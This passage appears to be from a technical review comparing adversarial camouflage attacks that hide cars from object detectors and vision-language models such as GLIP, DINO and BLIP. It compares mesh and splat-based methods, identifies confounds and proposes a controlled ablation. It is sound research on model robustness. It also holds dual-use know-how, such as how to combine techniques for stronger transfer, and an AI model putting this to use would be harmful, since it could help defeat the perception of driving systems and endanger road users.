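| GRAC | Mesh | 15.2 | 37.0 | 13.9 | 18.9 | 10.5 | 45.6 | 25.2 |
| GCAC | Mesh | 12.1 | 30.8 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 9.5 | 35.6 | 20.8 |
| PGA | Splats | 3.2 | 30.2 | 6.2 | 15.3 | 5.6 | 33.8 | 18.2 |
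| RAUCA-E2E | Mesh | 11.2 | 13.0 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 3.9 | 40.4 | 14.6 |
| R-PGA | Splats | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 25.2 | 7.7 |

Mesh attacks can transfer. RAUCA-E2E lowered Faster R-CNN's score to 2.6%, below the 11.2% scored by the surrogate model used to build the attack. The near-total failure of vertex colours in the TT3D experiment is therefore weak evidence about modern mesh camouflage, at least when the aim is only to hide a car.

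PGA was much stronger than RAUCA-E2E on the surrogate, but RAUCA-E2E was stronger on four of the five victims. The 3.6-point difference between their averages is too small to show that the mesh method transfers better, because PGA's results for its default settings differed by 5 to 6 points on two victims between the original paper and its supplement. Still, these results count against the idea that splat rendering improves transfer by itself.

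R-PGA had the lowest score on every detector, and its average across the victim detectors was 6.9 points below RAUCA-E2E's. Most of this gap came from PVT, YOLOX and Mask R-CNN. The two methods were almost equal on Faster R-CNN, where there was little room for improvement.

R-PGA adds relightable splats, translated backgrounds and more frequent sampling of difficult views. Removing any one of them raised the victim average to between 10.3% and 13.5%, still below RAUCA-E2E's, so no single addition explains R-PGA's lead. Lou and colleagues don't test a version without all three. The closest is PGA, at 18.2%, which suggests that the additions matter more than the use of splats.

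An attacker could probably use all three with a mesh. The sampling rule needs only a loss for each view, and the background network needs only a picture of the relit car. Ordinary mesh renderers can also relight a surface if they have its paint colour and material. Splats make it easier to reconstruct a real car that has no ready-made model, but the CARLA experiment doesn't test that advantage, because CARLA already has the mesh.

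Seven of the ten camera angles look down at the car by 30 degrees or more, which is unusual for driving and closer to a drone's view. This may be one reason the detectors scored only 52% to 74% on the unpainted car.

### Better optimisation with a mesh renderer

Two mesh methods from 2025 are designed to make better use of gradients from different views. One of them, GCAC (Liang et al., *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*), addresses uneven sampling and conflicts between views.

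The sampling problem arises because a distant car covers few pixels. At 20 metres it covers about a sixteenth as many as at 5 metres, so far fewer points on the texture receive a gradient. The points between them do not change, which can break the pattern into isolated dots. GCAC calibrates the gradients to reduce this difference between distances.

Gradients from different views can conflict when the same point is visible from several directions. If the front view's gradient would brighten a point by 1 unit and the side view's would darken it by 0.8 units, their average brightens it by only 0.1 units. GCAC reduces these conflicts by decorrelating the gradients.

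GRAC, the gradient-reweighted camouflage, models how light interacts with the car and gives some gradients more weight than others. In Lou and colleagues' comparison, GCAC's victim average was about 5 points lower than RAUCA's, while GRAC's was less than 1 point lower. The GCAC and GRAC baselines were probably run properly, because GRAC, GCAC and R-PGA have several researchers in common.

RAUCA-E2E changes RAUCA to optimise the car's unwrapped texture image end to end, which reduces sampling errors. The victim average fell from 26.0% with RAUCA to 14.6% with RAUCA-E2E. This 11.4-point improvement in transfer is larger than R-PGA's lead over RAUCA-E2E, and it was made without a radiance field or splats. Some of it could come from other differences between the two RAUCA versions.

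The camouflages ranked differently on the toy car than in the simulator: YOLOv3 scored 56.2% against GCAC and 62.7% against GRAC, compared with 32.8% against the older ACTIVE. GCAC did about as well as ACTIVE in normal light, but YOLOv3's score against it rose to 63.5% in strong light and 81.5% in low light. A small lead in CARLA is therefore a weak guide to which camouflage will work when printed.

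### Comparisons that favour one side

Zhang and colleagues compare 3DGAA with nine earlier attacks, including FCA, DTA, ACTIVE, RAUCA and TT3D. They adapted all of them to the same setups and rendering settings. The full version of 3DGAA had the strongest result.

3DGAA's digital tests probably use splat renders, because the attack changes the positions and opacity of splats, and CARLA can't show those changes unless the object is first converted into a mesh. If they do, 3DGAA was tested in the renderer it was optimised for, while the mesh attacks had to be transferred to it. R-PGA's comparison is fairer because every pattern has to work as paint on the same kind of simulated car.

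3DGAA's test with printed textures avoids this problem. In that test, the detectors averaged about 30% against 3DGAA and 60% against FCA. But FCA was the weakest mesh method in the R-PGA comparison by 14 points, so it is an easy baseline to beat. The nine baselines also don't include PGA, GRAC or RAUCA-E2E.

The driving experiment by Abeysirigoonawardena and others had the opposite bias, against the NeRF objects, because only those had to transfer to a new scene. They still disturbed the car about as much as the mesh objects did.

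### What would separate the renderer from everything else

These comparisons change several things at once:

| Comparison | Renderer during optimisation | What the attack changes | Source of the shape | Random conditions | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TT3D and vertex colours | Mesh for both | Different | Probably the same | Not stated for the baseline | Probably the same renderer |
| PGA and RAUCA-E2E | Different | Different | Different | Different | CARLA for both |
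| R-PGA and RAUCA-E2E | Different | Different | Different | Different | CARLA for both |
| 3DGAA and FCA, printed | Different | Different | Different | Probably different | Photographs for both |

The source of the shape matters because a car reconstructed from photographs may have blurred edges or a slightly uneven surface, which alone could make an attack transfer better or worse. The random conditions also matter because a pattern optimised under many kinds of light has an advantage in a test with varied weather, regardless of the renderer.

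A better experiment would build up from a mesh attack to a splat attack one change at a time:

| Version | Shape | What the attack changes | Renderer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The car's original mesh | A texture image | Mesh |
| B | A mesh extracted from a splat model | A texture image | Mesh |
| C | The splat model, with its splats held on that surface | A texture image that sets the splats' colours | Splat |
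| D | The same splats as C | The colour of each splat | Splat |
| E | The same mesh as B | The weights of a radiance field | Mesh |

Version C is the important one. Each splat takes its colour from the nearest point on the texture image, so the gradient passes through the splat renderer but changes the same numbers as in version B. If $S$ is the average drop in the victims' scores, then

$$S_D-S_A=\underbrace{(S_B-S_A)}_{\text{reconstructed shape}}+\underbrace{(S_C-S_B)}_{\text{renderer}}+\underbrace{(S_D-S_C)}_{\text{free splat colours}}.$$

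Suppose the drops for A, B, C and D are 50, 49, 50 and 56 points. The splat attack is then 6 points stronger than the mesh attack, but the renderer accounts for only 1 of those points. Comparing B with E would separately test whether TT3D's radiance field still helps when compared with a good texture attack.

All five versions would need the same surrogate, loss, camera positions, lighting and backgrounds. The researchers should also adjust the penalties until the visible changes are about equally large, and compare transfer at equal success on the surrogate. Otherwise, one version might transfer better just because it is stronger or more conspicuous.

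They would then bake each result into a texture for the original mesh and test it in a renderer that none of the versions had used, such as Blender. Printing a few of the textures and photographing them would show whether the ranking also holds with a real camera. An unpainted car and one with random colours would serve as controls.

The experiment also needs repeated optimisations, which the existing comparisons don't report. If the victim average varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the difference between two versions with $n$ runs each would be $5\sqrt{2/n}$. That is about 7 points with one run each, as large as R-PGA's lead over RAUCA-E2E, and 1.8 points with 16 runs each. More photographs of the same camouflage wouldn't reduce this error.

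### Newer detectors and vision-language models

Most of the models attacked in these studies are old. The R-PGA comparison uses detectors published between 2015 and 2021, and the newest of 3DGAA's six detectors is YOLOv8, from 2023.

Lou and colleagues also tested their YOLOv3 camouflages on two stronger models, DINO and GLIP. This DINO is a transformer-based detector with a fixed list of classes, although they call both models vision foundation models. GLIP is a vision-language model that looks for objects described in text.

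| Car | DINO, AP@0.5 | GLIP, AP@0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpainted | 89.9% | 93.9% |
| Best mesh camouflage | 76.7% | 68.9% |
| PGA | 83.2% | 72.6% |
| R-PGA | 74.2% | 67.5% |

The names of five mesh methods in this test don't match their scores in the main comparison, so it isn't clear which mesh method did best. But R-PGA beats the best mesh result by only 2.5 points on DINO and 1.4 on GLIP, and PGA falls short of that result on both. All the attacks are also much weaker in this test. DINO scored about as well on the R-PGA car as YOLOX did on the unpainted one. Large effects on older detectors may therefore be a poor guide to the effects on newer ones.

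Huang and colleagues tested TT3D on Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text prompts, and BLIP, which writes captions. Grounding DINO found the target object with a confidence above 0.5 in 76.9% of cases. This figure may overstate the attack's success, because the paper doesn't describe the prompts or test unaltered objects. If the prompt named only the target, the detector might have applied that name to any object alone on the white background.

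BLIP's captions for three views of each of 100 objects contained the target label in 32.3% of cases. This test is stricter because the model had to produce the label itself, and a caption with a synonym would apparently have counted as a failure. Neither test includes the vertex-colour baseline, so the results show that TT3D can transfer to other tasks but not that a mesh attack would do worse.

None of the reported tests of Adv3D, TT3D, PGA, R-PGA and 3DGAA include a commercial driving system or a general-purpose multimodal assistant. Some of the newest targets in this field, such as the detector GeoBEV and the robot-control model π0.5, appear in studies of attacks made with mesh renderers.
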